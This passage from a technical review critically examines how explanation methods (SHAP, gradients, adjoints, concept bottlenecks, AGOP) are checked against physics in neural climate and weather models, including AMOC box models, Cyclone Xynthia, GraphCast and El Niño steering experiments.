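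Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They ran SHAP on blocks of neighboring cells and got almost the same scores as when they ran it on single cells and added up the results. They argue that the two would differ if correlation were distorting the scores. But the target in this benchmark is a sum of separate contributions, and for such a function the Shapley value of a block always equals the sum of its cells' values. The two calculations should therefore agree for any network that has learned a roughly additive function. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and colleagues found that explanations at different scales could describe the model in completely opposite ways.

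The blocks are more useful as a remedy, because going from single cells to two-by-two blocks substantially raised the match with the correct contributions. The networks had therefore differed mostly in how they divided contributions among neighboring cells. But each cell in this ocean covers 10° of latitude and about 11° of longitude, so near the equator a two-by-two block is roughly 2,200 km by 2,500 km.

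Krell and colleagues also suggest training several networks and checking whether their explanations agree. In their experiments, the closer the ten maps for a given input were to each other, the closer they tended to be to the correct map. This check can be too optimistic if the networks share errors. If each map were the correct map plus independent errors, two maps that each had a correlation of 0.8 with the correct map would have a correlation of only $0.8^2 = 0.64$ with each other. Krell and colleagues found that the correlations between maps and the correlations with the correct map had similar distributions, so unless both were close to 1, the networks must have shared some of their errors. A researcher who assumed independent errors and saw a correlation of 0.8 between the networks' maps would expect a correlation of about 0.89 with the correct map.

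In statistics, a Rashomon set is a group of equally skilful models that use their inputs differently. Krell and colleagues cite advice from Flora and colleagues that an explanation valid for only one model in the set can help researchers debug that model, but can mislead them about the climate if the explanations for other models in the set differ.

### Two boxes of seawater

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water toward Europe, and it may be able to collapse abruptly. Continuous measurements cover only about 20 years. Dräger and Sonnewald (2024), in *The Importance of Architecture Choice in Deep Learning for Climate Applications*, therefore trained networks on a simple model with known equations, which the oceanographer Henry Stommel published in 1961. It reduces the Atlantic to two boxes of water. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta T$ be the differences in salinity and temperature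 between the first box and the second, and $V$ the volume of each box. Salt makes water denser and warmth makes it lighter, and the circulation $q$ is proportional to the difference in density:

$$q = k(\beta\,\Delta S - \alpha\,\Delta T)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta S}{dt} = -\frac{2}{V}\big(|q|\,\Delta S + F_s\big), \qquad \frac{d\Delta T}{dt} = -\frac{2}{V}\big(|q|\,\Delta T + F_t\big)$$

The circulation mixes the boxes and evens out their differences, while the forcing terms, $F_s$ for fresh water and $F_t$ for heat, keep creating new ones.

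Stommel's model is well known for its tipping point, which appears when the atmosphere holds the temperature difference steady. Choose units in which temperature alone would drive a circulation of 1, and let $s$ be the opposing effect of fresh water, so that $q = 1 - s$. The circulation is steady when

$$|1 - s|\,s = F$$

where $F$ is the freshwater forcing. For $F = 0.2$, this has two stable solutions, a strong circulation of 0.72 and a weak reversed one of −0.17, with an unstable solution of 0.28 between them. Once $F$ exceeds 0.25, only the reversed circulation remains, and $q$ drops from 0.5 to about −0.2. The collapse feeds itself, because a weaker circulation brings in less salt, which makes the first box lighter still.

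Dräger and Sonnewald simulated 150,000 years under six set-ups. They ran each of three forcing patterns twice, once with fresh water alone and a linear density formula, and once with fresh water and heat and a realistic, nonlinear formula. They trained three kinds of network on the first 70% of each simulation and tested them on the rest. These were an ordinary dense (fully connected) network, an ensemble that averaged the predictions of several dense networks, and a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. The table gives the results for networks that received the salinity, the temperature (where it varied) and the forcing.

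| Forcing | Fresh water only | Fresh water and heat |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | Ensemble most accurate, Bayesian network very uncertain | Dense networks accurate, Bayesian network diverged |
| Regular sine wave | Dense networks accurate, Bayesian network smoothed over the tipping points | Dense networks accurate, Bayesian network nearly constant during recoveries |
| Sine wave of changing strength | All three missed a collapse and recovery in the test period | A tipping point in the test period slightly misaligned |

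For comparison, they trained other networks that received only the last ten values of the circulation itself. Such a network can forecast well using simple rules that don't involve salt or heat. If the circulation follows a sine wave that repeats every 1,000 steps, predicting the previous value again gives an error of at most about 0.6% of the wave's amplitude, and extending the line through the last two values is about 160 times more accurate.

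### The salinity rule

To tell physical understanding from imitation, Dräger and Sonnewald explained the networks with SHAP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs. The researchers acknowledge that no formal test of physical understanding exists, but propose as a rule of thumb that a network has probably learned the physics if salinity gets high scores, or if the salinities of the two boxes get scores with opposite signs.

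By this standard, the dense networks did well. They relied mainly on salinity and a few other inputs, while the Bayesian networks relied on many. Among the networks given only past circulation, the dense ones relied mainly on the last two or three values, and the Bayesian ones used a less sensible selection. Dräger and Sonnewald conclude that the dense networks learned a sensible representation of the physics and that the Bayesian networks picked up spurious correlations.

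The rule asks very little of a network in the freshwater-only set-ups. With no heat forcing, the temperature difference fades to almost zero, and the researchers left it out of the inputs. The circulation is then

$$q = k\beta\,\Delta S$$

so the network only has to multiply one of its inputs by a constant. Any accurate network will probably give salinity a high score. It does not need the equations for how salinity changes over time, which produce the collapses, because the researchers solved those equations before training and gave the network the results.

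This makes the missed collapse more puzzling. Dräger and Sonnewald ask whether a system with nonstationary forcing (forcing whose strength changes over time) is too complex for neural networks to represent. But the networks received the salinity difference for the same moment they had to predict, so a network that had learned to multiply it by $k\beta$ could not have missed the event, however unusual the forcing. The networks must have learned something else that fitted the training period. For example, they may have relied partly on the forcing, which is also an input and moves with the circulation.

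The missed event may not have been a true tipping point either. Without a temperature difference, the equations have only one steady state for each level of forcing, in which the circulation is proportional to the square root of the forcing. The circulation can change steeply when the forcing is near zero, but it cannot jump between stable states.

The part of the rule about opposite signs holds for gradients but not always for attributions, as in the earlier two-input El Niño example. Salt only moves between the boxes, so when one gets saltier the other gets fresher. Suppose the boxes start at 12 and 20 grams per kilogram and one gram moves, giving 13 and 19. With the linear density formula and the paper's value of 0.8 for $\beta$, each change raises the density difference by 0.8. A perfect network's two attributions relative to the starting state therefore have the same sign, and the network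 fails the test. If the baseline is pure water instead, the attributions are 10.4 and −15.2, and the same network passes.

Conservation of salt also means that the two salinities always add up to 32, so each determines the other. Since the difference $S_1 - S_2$ equals $2S_1 - 32$, a network could ignore the second box and still make no errors in the simulation. Salinity would get a high score, but the network would go wrong if the total amount of salt changed.

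In the actual results under the steady freshwater trend, different networks produced similar attribution maps, but some had reversed signs. Dräger and Sonnewald attribute the reversals to the random starting weights. In the equations, a saltier first box always increases $q$, so at least one network or map had the direction wrong, unless the maps used different reference inputs. A rule that considers only the size of a score cannot detect such an error.

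Dräger and Sonnewald report that the attribution maps gave no sign of the misaligned tipping point in the set-up with heat. An attribution divides a network's prediction among its inputs, so it can look sensible even when the network predicts a collapse at the wrong time. The maps of the Bayesian networks did look suspicious, but those networks also forecast badly, so the problem was visible without the maps. Their failure may not apply to Bayesian networks in general, because one of them captured the circulation after the researchers tuned another setting.

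Because the equations are known, researchers could apply a stricter test by comparing the network's gradient with the one the equations imply. With the linear density formula, the gradient should be $k\beta$ for the salinity difference, $-k\alpha$ for the temperature difference, and zero for both kinds of forcing. With the paper's values, a temperature difference of one degree should affect the output a quarter as much as a salinity difference of one gram per kilogram, in the opposite direction. Researchers could also feed in combinations of salinity and temperature that never occur together in the simulation, and compare the network's output with the formula. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) cites a later paper by Suri and Sonnewald, *Machine Learning at the Tipping Point*, on validating physical dependencies in the Atlantic circulation.

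Other recent studies of the overturning circulation test networks on harder tasks. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) uses a box model in which the circulation collapses in some runs but not others under identical forcing, so a network cannot predict collapse from the forcing alone. *Predicting the distance of the AMOC to its tipping point using CNNs* (2026) describes a convolutional network that estimates how close the circulation is to collapse.

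Wu, Jochum and colleagues (2025), in *Machine guided derivation of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) strength*, sought a readable equation for the strength of the circulation. They trained networks to predict it in a climate model, used a causal framework to pick out the key variables, and then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Oceanographers can compare such a formula with theory term by term. But correlated variables can replace one another in a formula, just as they can in a network, so the result depends heavily on whether the causal framework picked the right ones.

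### Named concepts inside the network

Instead of explaining a finished network, designers can force it to make its forecast from quantities that oceanographers recognize. Suri, Ringel and Sonnewald (2026), in *OceanCBM*, did this for the heat content of the mixed layer, the upper part of the ocean that exchanges heat with the atmosphere. Extra heat there is a precursor of marine heatwaves. From six months of data on the North Atlantic, their network forecasts the heat content one month ahead. It first estimates maps of several "concepts" $c_i$, then adds them up with fixed weights:

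$$\hat{y} = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + w_3 c_3 + w_4 c_4 + w_5 c_5$$

The first four concepts are the heat exchanged when the layer deepens, the change in the current with depth (vertical shear), the water's resistance to vertical mixing, and the rate at which the layer's depth changes. Training penalizes errors in these four maps as well as errors in the forecast. The fifth is a "free concept", a map that the network can fill with anything that improves the forecast.

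Suri and colleagues compared this design with a version that had only the four named concepts and another with no named concepts. They trained each version five times, using the same five sets of random starting weights. All three versions had practically identical skill, with a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.92 between forecast and actual departures from the monthly average, averaged over each season.

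The weights differed much more. The researchers divided the absolute value of each weight by the sum of all the absolute values and compared the shares across the five networks. They found no consistent strategy in the version without named concepts. The version with only named concepts was also inconsistent, with some networks relying mainly on vertical shear and others on the heat exchange and the change in depth. The full design, with four named concepts and a free one, was noticeably steadier, but its weights still varied. Suri and colleagues take the remaining variation as a sign that their list of concepts is incomplete and that researchers need to train more than one network.

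Disagreement on this scale is to be expected, given the experiments of Krell and colleagues. The training data cover about 384 months, 80% of a 40-year reanalysis. The reanalysis provides five slightly different versions of each month, which the researchers treated as independent samples, but five versions of the same month contain much less information than five different months.

Comparing weights can also exaggerate or hide differences. If a network doubles every value on its free map and halves the weight, the forecast stays the same but the free concept's share falls. In the version without named concepts, two networks could compute the same maps in a different order, and their weights would look inconsistent. A fairer comparison would first match up the unnamed maps, then compare the products $w_i c_i$, which are the concepts' contributions to the forecast.

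Naming a concept also doesn't guarantee that the network's map of it represents only that concept. In the version with only named concepts, the estimated vertical shear had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.57 with the actual shear, depending on the season. Even at 0.57, the two share only about a third of their variance, so the "shear" map could also carry other information about heat. Adding the free concept raised the correlation to between 0.58 and 0.67. Suri and colleagues suggest that the free concept absorbs variability that the network would otherwise have put into the shear map, which would mean that the networks that seemed to rely on shear were relying partly on something else.

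The free concept has a large weight in the full design, and its map is close to the forecast over much of the North Atlantic. Suri and colleagues reply that the two differ along the major currents, in a pattern that reverses between winter and summer, so the forecast is not simply a copy of the free map. This reasonably answers the objection that the named concepts do nothing. But the five networks may still be more consistent mainly because each has learned to produce an approximate forecast in the free map, which would not make the networks more physical.

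Suri and colleagues also applied the model to the 2012 marine heatwave in the Gulf of Maine. Its maps for the preceding months showed an already warm mixed layer above water that strongly resisted mixing, which would have trapped heat near the surface. This agrees with earlier studies that attributed the heatwave mostly to the atmosphere. However, the diagnosis comes from reading the concept maps and does not depend on how the network combined the four quantities they show, which oceanographers can calculate directly from the reanalysis.

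A simple experiment would show whether the network uses the named quantities. Researchers could replace its estimates of the four concepts with reanalysis values, keep the free map and the weights unchanged, and recompute the forecast. If the named maps contain only what their names indicate, the forecast should stay as good or improve. If it gets much worse, the network must have been using those maps to carry other information.

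## Checks of explanations against physical models

The equations of a two-box ocean model are short enough to differentiate by hand, which gives a correct gradient to compare with a neural network's gradient. Nobody can do this for the real atmosphere, but physical weather models approximate its equations, and their adjoint sensitivities (gradients of a forecast quantity with respect to the model's inputs) can serve as the reference.

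### Adjoint sensitivity

Suppose a forecaster wants to know which parts of today's weather matter most for the wind over the Bay of Biscay in 36 hours. They could change one starting value at a time, rerun the forecast and record the change in the wind, but a global model can have tens of millions of starting values, each requiring its own run. An adjoint model calculates how sensitive the wind is to every starting value with one forward run and one backward run.

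If one step of the forecast turns the state $x_0$ into $x_1$, a small change $\delta x_0$ turns into $\delta x_1 = M_1\,\delta x_0$. The matrix $M_1$ contains the derivative of every output of that step with respect to every input. For a quantity $J$ that depends on the state after $n$ steps, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = M_1^{\top} M_2^{\top} \cdots M_n^{\top}\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n}$$

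The adjoint model carries out these multiplications from right to left, so it works backward in time. For example, suppose three places, A, B and C, lie in a row from west to east. In each step, half the moisture at every place stays there and the wind carries the other half one place east. Let $J$ be the moisture at C after two steps. The sensitivity of $J$ to the moisture at A, B and C is (0, 0, 1) at that time, (0, 0.5, 0.5) one step earlier, and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) at the start. The sensitivity moves upstream as the calculation goes back in time, and forecasters expect the same in a real adjoint map.

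Backpropagation computes a network's gradients by the same multiplication, with the network's layers in place of the physical model's time steps. If $J$ and the inputs match, a gradient map from an AI weather model and an adjoint map from a physical model both show how sensitive $J$ is to each input, in the same units.

The physical map is an imperfect reference because an adjoint can depart from the response of the full model. *MITgcm-AD v2* (2024), which describes software for building adjoints of ocean and atmosphere models, gives three reasons: the response to a realistic change may not be linear, the programmers may have deliberately left out code that is hard to differentiate, or the adjoint may contain a mistake. Processes that switch on and off, such as rain, are especially difficult to handle.

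### Cyclone Xynthia

In February 2010, cyclone Xynthia hit western Europe and killed more than 50 people. In a 2014 adjoint study, James Doyle and colleagues used a physical weather model called COAMPS to find out what in the starting weather had controlled the strength of the cyclone's winds. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues repeated the calculation with an AI weather model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025).

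SFNO was trained on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2015. It takes in 73 variables on a 0.25° grid and predicts their values six hours later, so a 36-hour forecast takes six steps. The researchers started the forecast at noon on 26 February, averaged the kinetic energy of the surface wind over the Bay of Biscay at the end of the forecast, and backpropagated from that average to the starting weather.

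The two sets of maps look very similar. Both show a narrow filament of moist air running from west of the Azores toward Portugal, inside an atmospheric river, with negative bands beside it. More moisture in the filament and less beside it would have strengthened the winds. For the north–south wind about 3 km up, both maps have the same S-shaped pattern off the coast of Portugal. SFNO's sensitivity to geopotential moved farther west as the forecast lengthened from 24 to 48 hours, as expected, since weather mostly travels east.

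This match is much better evidence than most matches between heat maps and known physics. The expected pattern had been published more than ten years earlier, and it is detailed enough that a network relying on a loose correlation would be unlikely to reproduce it. The maps are also plain gradients, so they were not multiplied by the input, which would have imprinted the storm's shape on them. Xynthia was in SFNO's training data but made up only about 0.01% of the samples, and nobody had trained the network to match sensitivities.

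The researchers call the comparison purely qualitative. The two models started from different analyses of the weather and used different grids. Some of the variables also differed, so one comparison was between relative humidity and specific humidity. The researchers judged the agreement by eye, using a separate color scale for each variable.

A numerical comparison is possible where the two models do share a variable. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) scores a network's gradient $\hat g$ against a physical model's adjoint $g$ in two ways:

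$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{\|\hat g - g\|}{\|g\|}$$

A map with the right pattern at half the right strength has a cosine similarity of 1 and a relative error of 0.5. The difference between the two measures matters for Storm Xynthia because SFNO's maps were coarser than those of COAMPS, and their highest sensitivities were generally lower.

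Baño-Medina and colleagues found two other differences. SFNO's wind forecast was sensitive to moisture high in the atmosphere. They know of no physical reason for this and suggest that the network may have learned a spurious correlation. The forecast was also much more sensitive to geopotential than to any other variable, and they report the same for two typhoons.

The dependence on geopotential may be partly a matter of bookkeeping. COAMPS derives geopotential from its other variables, while SFNO takes it as a separate input. But air expands when it warms, so the two cannot vary freely in nature. Warming the layer between 850 and 700 hPa by 1°C raises every pressure surface above it by about 6 meters, if the heights below stay fixed. SFNO's temperature gradient describes a warming that leaves those heights unchanged, which the real atmosphere cannot do. A fairer comparison with the physical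 model would use

$$\frac{dJ}{dT} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial T} + \sum_k \frac{\partial J}{\partial \Phi_k}\,\frac{d\Phi_k}{dT}$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the geopotential at each level above the warmed layer. The researchers compared only the first term.

The researchers then used the sensitivities to disturb the starting weather and ran the forecast again. They made the disturbance realistic by multiplying each sensitivity by the square of how much that variable changed during the 36 hours, then scaling the result so that the largest changes were about 1°C and 1 meter per second, similar to the errors in a real weather analysis. Adding the disturbance raised the kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay by up to 70 m²/s², in a storm whose values exceeded 200 m²/s², and subtracting it lowered the kinetic energy by about as much. Moving the disturbance 20° west, to an area of low sensitivity, had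 almost no effect.

These forward runs used SFNO, not COAMPS. They confirm that the gradients describe SFNO correctly, even for changes as large as 1°C. The evidence about physics comes from comparing the results with those of Doyle and colleagues, who had run their own disturbances through the physical model. The pattern of wind changes was similar in both models, but sea-level pressure changed less in SFNO. Nobody has put SFNO's disturbance into COAMPS, which would test directly whether it strengthens a storm simulated by a physical model.

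Baño-Medina and colleagues also write that AI sensitivities avoid the linear approximation that limits adjoint models to a few days. This is only partly right, because any model's gradient describes small changes. The advantage of a network is that its gradients take so little computation that researchers can recompute them as the starting state changes.

### GraphCast over six hours

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compares GraphCast's gradients with sensitivities from a physical model, MPAS-A. The forecast quantity is the temperature at one point in a jet stream six hours ahead, which is a single step for GraphCast. The two models disagreed most on sensitivity to the earlier temperature. GraphCast's forecast depended on the earlier temperature at exactly the same point and nowhere else, while the MPAS-A map had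 a wave pattern upstream. In a jet of 60 meters per second, air travels about 1,300 km in six hours, so the air that started at that point should be far downstream by the forecast time. GraphCast's sensitivity to the west–east wind was much better, with an upstream pattern of about the right shape and size, although it also had a spurious spot at the target point.

The design of GraphCast may explain the spot. The network computes a change and adds it to the current state, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + g(x_t)$. The derivative of a point's new value with respect to its old one is then

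$$1 + \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_i}$$

The second term must be exactly −1 for the wind to carry a disturbance away completely. Training rewards accurate forecasts but does not check this derivative. Because neighboring temperatures rise and fall together in the data, the network can forecast accurately with a different value and compensate at nearby points.

Tian and colleagues question whether GraphCast's tenfold stronger sensitivity to humidity is realistic, but the discrepancy may come partly from their reference, the MPAS-A adjoint. It leaves out convection and other small-scale processes, through which humidity has much of its effect on the weather. Tian and colleagues chose some of their test cases to reduce this problem, and the omission cannot explain the missing wave in the temperature map. The COAMPS adjoint included clouds, rain and convection, so it was a better reference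 for moisture.

Another model tested was NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations of air motion and uses neural networks only for smaller-scale processes. Its maps had a recognizable upstream pattern, but also noise at some heights, probably from the neural networks.

The contrast between SFNO and GraphCast could come from differences between the models or between the tests. An average over the whole Bay of Biscay smooths out small errors that a single target point would reveal. Running both networks on the same storm, with the same target and the same adjoint, would distinguish between the two explanations.

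### The 2021 heatwave

In late June 2021, an extreme heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest of North America. A GraphCast forecast started ten days earlier missed it. In Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, the researchers used gradients to find out what change in the starting weather would have produced a correct forecast. They measured the forecast's error $L$ against what actually happened, computed its gradient, and adjusted the starting state $x$ a little in the direction that reduced the error:

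$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. After up to 100 rounds, the error over the Pacific Northwest had fallen by more than 90%. The temperature changes needed were at most about 1°C anywhere on Earth, with a median of 0.05°C.

The gradient-based changes to the starting state may have improved GraphCast's heatwave forecast by correcting small errors in the reanalysis, or by compensating for errors in GraphCast itself. To test this, the researchers gave the same changed starting state to Pangu-Weather, another AI weather model. Its forecast improved by a similar amount, so they concluded that errors specific to GraphCast played little part.

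The conclusion did not hold in a larger sample. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, optimized 732 starting states from 2020. Four days ahead, the changes reduced GraphCast's error by 62% on average but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Some of the gap comes from transferring the changes between models, because Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast needs. Even so, the researchers now describe the changes as a mixture of corrections to the starting weather conditions and adjustments for the model's own errors.

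The average of the 732 changes makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements suggest that the reanalysis makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2% over 30 days. Almost all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which are much harder to check against observations.

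In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting weather fixed and adjusted GraphCast instead. Training about 90,000 extra parameters, equal to 0.25% of the network's own, reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting weather had. The reduction in error therefore cannot show whether the original error came from the starting weather or the model. For example, if a forecast computes $2 \times 3 = 6$ and the right answer is 7, changing either the 3 to 3.5 or the 2 to about 2.33 corrects it.

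The researchers then optimized the changes to the weather and to GraphCast's weights together, but accepted a weather change only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the weather changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the rule, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. With the weight changes included, GraphCast's total improvement was 75%. Much of what had looked like a correction to the atmosphere was therefore specific to GraphCast.

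None of these three studies ran the optimized weather through a physical model. Pangu-Weather is a useful check because its design differs from GraphCast's, but it was trained on the same reanalysis. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that errors shared by both models could pass their test.

### Sea surface temperature in a generative model

Climate scientists also want to know how the atmosphere responds to the pattern of ocean temperatures. They usually warm one patch of ocean at a time in a physical climate model, which can take thousands of simulated years. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) instead computes these responses from cBottle, a network that generates plausible weather maps for a given date and pattern of sea surface temperature.

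cBottle starts from random noise $X_T$ and turns it into a weather map $X_0$ in many small steps, following an equation $dX_t/dt = u(X_t, t, c)$, where $c$ is the sea surface temperature. Ordinary backpropagation through all of the steps is not feasible. The researchers instead calculate a second quantity, $a_t$, which measures how much the result $q$ depends on the half-finished map at step $t$:

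$$\frac{da_t}{dt} = -a_t\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial X_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial c} = \int_T^0 a_t\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial c}\,dt$$

This again uses the adjoint method, but applies it to the steps that generate a map rather than to how the atmosphere changes over time. In one example, $q$ is the sunlight reflected to space from part of the Indian Ocean.

To check the gradients, Dobra and colleagues changed the sea surface temperature by a small amount $\delta c$, ran cBottle again, and compared the actual change in its output with the change that the gradients predicted:

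$$\Delta q \approx \bar{g} \cdot \delta c$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the actual change, and $\bar{g}$ is the average of the gradients before and after the ocean temperature changed.

The researchers repeated a version of this test for all 45 of cBottle's variables, using 32 pairs of ocean maps one day apart. Variables high in the atmosphere agreed best. The researchers attribute this to those variables' weaker connection with the ocean, which makes them smoother functions of the ocean's temperature.

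The test checks the gradients only against the emulator itself. The convection network that relied on upper humidity would also pass, because its gradients correctly described its own behavior. Dobra and colleagues state that the sensitivities may not make physical sense, particularly for the warmer oceans expected under climate change, and leave a physical comparison to future work. They also set the random noise to zero in all these tests, whereas a representative sensitivity would average over many random draws.

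### The average gradient outer product

In October 2026, Hui and colleagues went beyond comparing maps and used their explanations to alter a physical model's simulation. They had trained three small networks (a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer) on 10,000 years of output from the Zebiak–Cane model. All three accounted for more than 95% of the variance in El Niño temperatures ten months ahead in simulated years they had not trained on.

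Their new explanation method pools the gradients from all the training inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$. A simple average would not work, since gradients with opposite signs would cancel. So they multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix, called the outer product, and average the matrices:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(z_j)\,\nabla f(z_j)^{\top}$$

This is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). It records which patterns of change the network usually responds to strongly. To explain the forecast for a particular ocean state $x$, they apply the square root of the matrix to the departure from the average state $\mu$, and scale the result to length 1:

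$$e(x) = \frac{M^{1/2}(x - \mu)}{\|M^{1/2}(x - \mu)\|}$$

The map therefore emphasizes patterns that affect the network's output and are also present in this event. For the two-input network $x_1 - x_2$, the gradient is always $(1, -1)$, and the method returns $(0.71, -0.71)$ for the input $(1, -1)$. Unlike Integrated Gradients, it gives the two regions opposite signs. The method also returns the same map for the input $(1, 0)$, so a region can have a strong color even when its conditions are exactly average.

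The researchers scored each explanation in four ways. Two scores concern the network's forecast, and the other two concern the map:

- **Sensitivity** is $|\nabla f(x) \cdot e| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$, the effect of a small step along the map as a fraction of the largest possible effect.
- **Attribution** is the score reported earlier for how well the map's pattern reproduces the original forecast. With $\alpha = e \cdot (x - \mu)$, it is the ratio of $f(\mu + \alpha e) - f(\mu)$ to $f(x) - f(\mu)$, inverted if its size is greater than 1.
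- **Robustness** is the average overlap, $e(x) \cdot e(z)$, with the maps for the most similar 1% of training inputs.
- **Coherence** measures how alike neighboring grid points are. For two neighbors with scores $a$ and $b$ it is $2ab/(a^2 + b^2)$, which is 1 if they are equal and −1 if they are opposite.

The table gives the scores for the convolutional network's forecast of the most extreme El Niño in the test data.

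| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

AGOP's most impressive result is its attribution score, though on the fully connected network the plain gradient scored 0.87, close to AGOP's 0.90. AGOP's robustness comes partly from using the same matrix $M$ for every input, which gives similar ocean states similar maps even if the network treats them very differently. For one-month forecasts, all four methods scored at least 0.94 for robustness and 0.85 for coherence, so the choice of method mattered mainly for longer forecasts.

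Coherence does not measure whether a map describes the network. On the vision transformer, AGOP's map of thermocline depth contained blocks with no obvious physical meaning. The blocks follow the patches into which the transformer divides the ocean, each of which covers 2 by 3 grid points, or about 4° of latitude by 17° of longitude. The map's coherence was only 0.34, but its attribution score was 0.95, the highest of any map in the comparison, so the blocks may accurately show how the transformer works. If so, a network can forecast El Niño very well while responding to the ocean in a physically implausible way. The researchers based their physical interpretation on the convolutional network, whose map was smoothest, but some of that smoothness may come from the network's design rather than the ocean.

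The change in the maps with lead time gives some support to the physical interpretation. Ten months ahead, the thermocline and the currents dominate. One month ahead, sea surface temperature accounts for about 90% of the map (measured by squared scores). This shift would be expected if the ocean's predictive signal stays below the surface until El Niño is close. The La Niña map is nearly the reverse of the El Niño map, with a cosine similarity of −0.96 for the thermocline, but this is weaker support because reversing $x - \mu$ in the formula always reverses the map, whatever the network has learned.

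### Steering the physical model

To test the maps, Hui and colleagues pushed the Zebiak–Cane model itself toward them. The model's internal state has 28,591 numbers and the network sees only a coarser version of it, so they could not simply add the map to the ocean. Instead they made nine small changes, $a_1$ to $a_9$, over three months, and had an optimizer choose the changes that were cheapest overall:

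$$\text{minimize } \sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i^{\top} C^{+} a_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad e^{\top}x = q$$

The constraint requires the ocean at the end of the three months to match the map $e$ to a chosen degree $q$. The matrix $C$ holds the covariances of the model's natural variations, and $C^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, so changes that often occur in the simulation incur a small penalty and unusual combinations incur a large one. The researchers then let the model run freely for another ten months.

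The researchers first altered the extreme events. When they reduced the ocean's match with the map, the El Niño and the La Niña weakened and eventually reversed. Increasing the match beyond its original value had little or no further effect. They then tested ten ordinary starting states. Nine of the ten El Niño runs ended within 0.15°C of the reference event. The nine completed La Niña runs ended between −1.46°C and −1.86°C, short of the reference value of −2.14°C. The optimizer failed to find acceptable changes for the tenth.

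They repeated the experiment with other explanation methods. AGOP produced the strongest average warming for El Niño. Every completed run that used AGOP or the plain gradient moved the temperature in the intended direction, but Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP were less consistent. The inconsistency fits these two methods' low attribution scores on the convolutional network, and confirms in a physical model that the regions highlighted on an attribution map do not reliably show how to produce the event.

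The steering experiment is the most direct test of a climate explanation described so far, because it intervenes in the physical system that the network was trying to predict. Its result is still easy to overread, since the optimizer changes more than the map. In a simplified version with a single change $a$ that takes effect at once, the cheapest solution is

$$a = q\,\frac{C e}{e^{\top} C e}$$

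The model therefore receives $Ce$, the pattern that naturally accompanies the map, rather than $e$ itself. Suppose two regions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and only the first drives El Niño. A misleading map that highlights only the second has $e = (0, 1)$. When the optimizer raises the second region by 2, it also raises the first by 1.8. El Niño then develops because of the first region, and the map appears to pass the test. Successful steering shows that ocean states matching the map tend to develop into El Niño, but not that each highlighted region contributes. Changing the thermocline in the southeastern lobe while holding the equator fixed would test whether that lobe contributes.

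A much simpler pattern also steered the model. The researchers averaged the ocean states before the strongest 10% of events, 20 El Niños and 23 La Niñas, and used these composites in place of an explanation. Every run that used a composite moved in the intended direction, and for La Niña the average cooling was about as strong as with AGOP. A composite requires no neural network, and it would also have shown the southeastern lobe, because the thermocline anomaly there had the expected sign before all 43 events.

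AGOP does differ from the composites in its ocean currents. They account for 54.5% of the El Niño map and 58.0% of the La Niña map, again by squared scores, but their cosine similarity with the currents in the composites is only 0.33 and 0.36. The currents the network is most sensitive to are therefore not typical of the months before strong events in the simulation. They could have a real influence that is hard to see in an average. The network could also be using them to cancel a disturbance in another input, as with a suppressor variable. Hui and colleagues advise reading the currents as sensitivities of the network and did not steer the model with the currents alone.

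The Zebiak–Cane model also supplied the training data, so successful steering shows that the network learned something about that model. COAMPS, by contrast, was not used to train SFNO, so its agreement with SFNO on Xynthia is independent evidence. The Zebiak–Cane model reduces the atmosphere to one layer and the ocean to a warm layer on top of motionless deep water. Any El Niño precursor that depends on this simplification would pass the steering test but fail in the Pacific. The maps also come from networks trained on 10,000 years of data, about a hundred times the length of the observational record.

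## Studies of the internal features of AI weather models

A gradient map shows how a network's output depends on its inputs, but not the calculation in between. For example, a map of GraphCast's temperature sensitivities had a spurious spot, but it did not show which layer had produced the spot. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore looked for recognizable weather patterns in the models' internal features.

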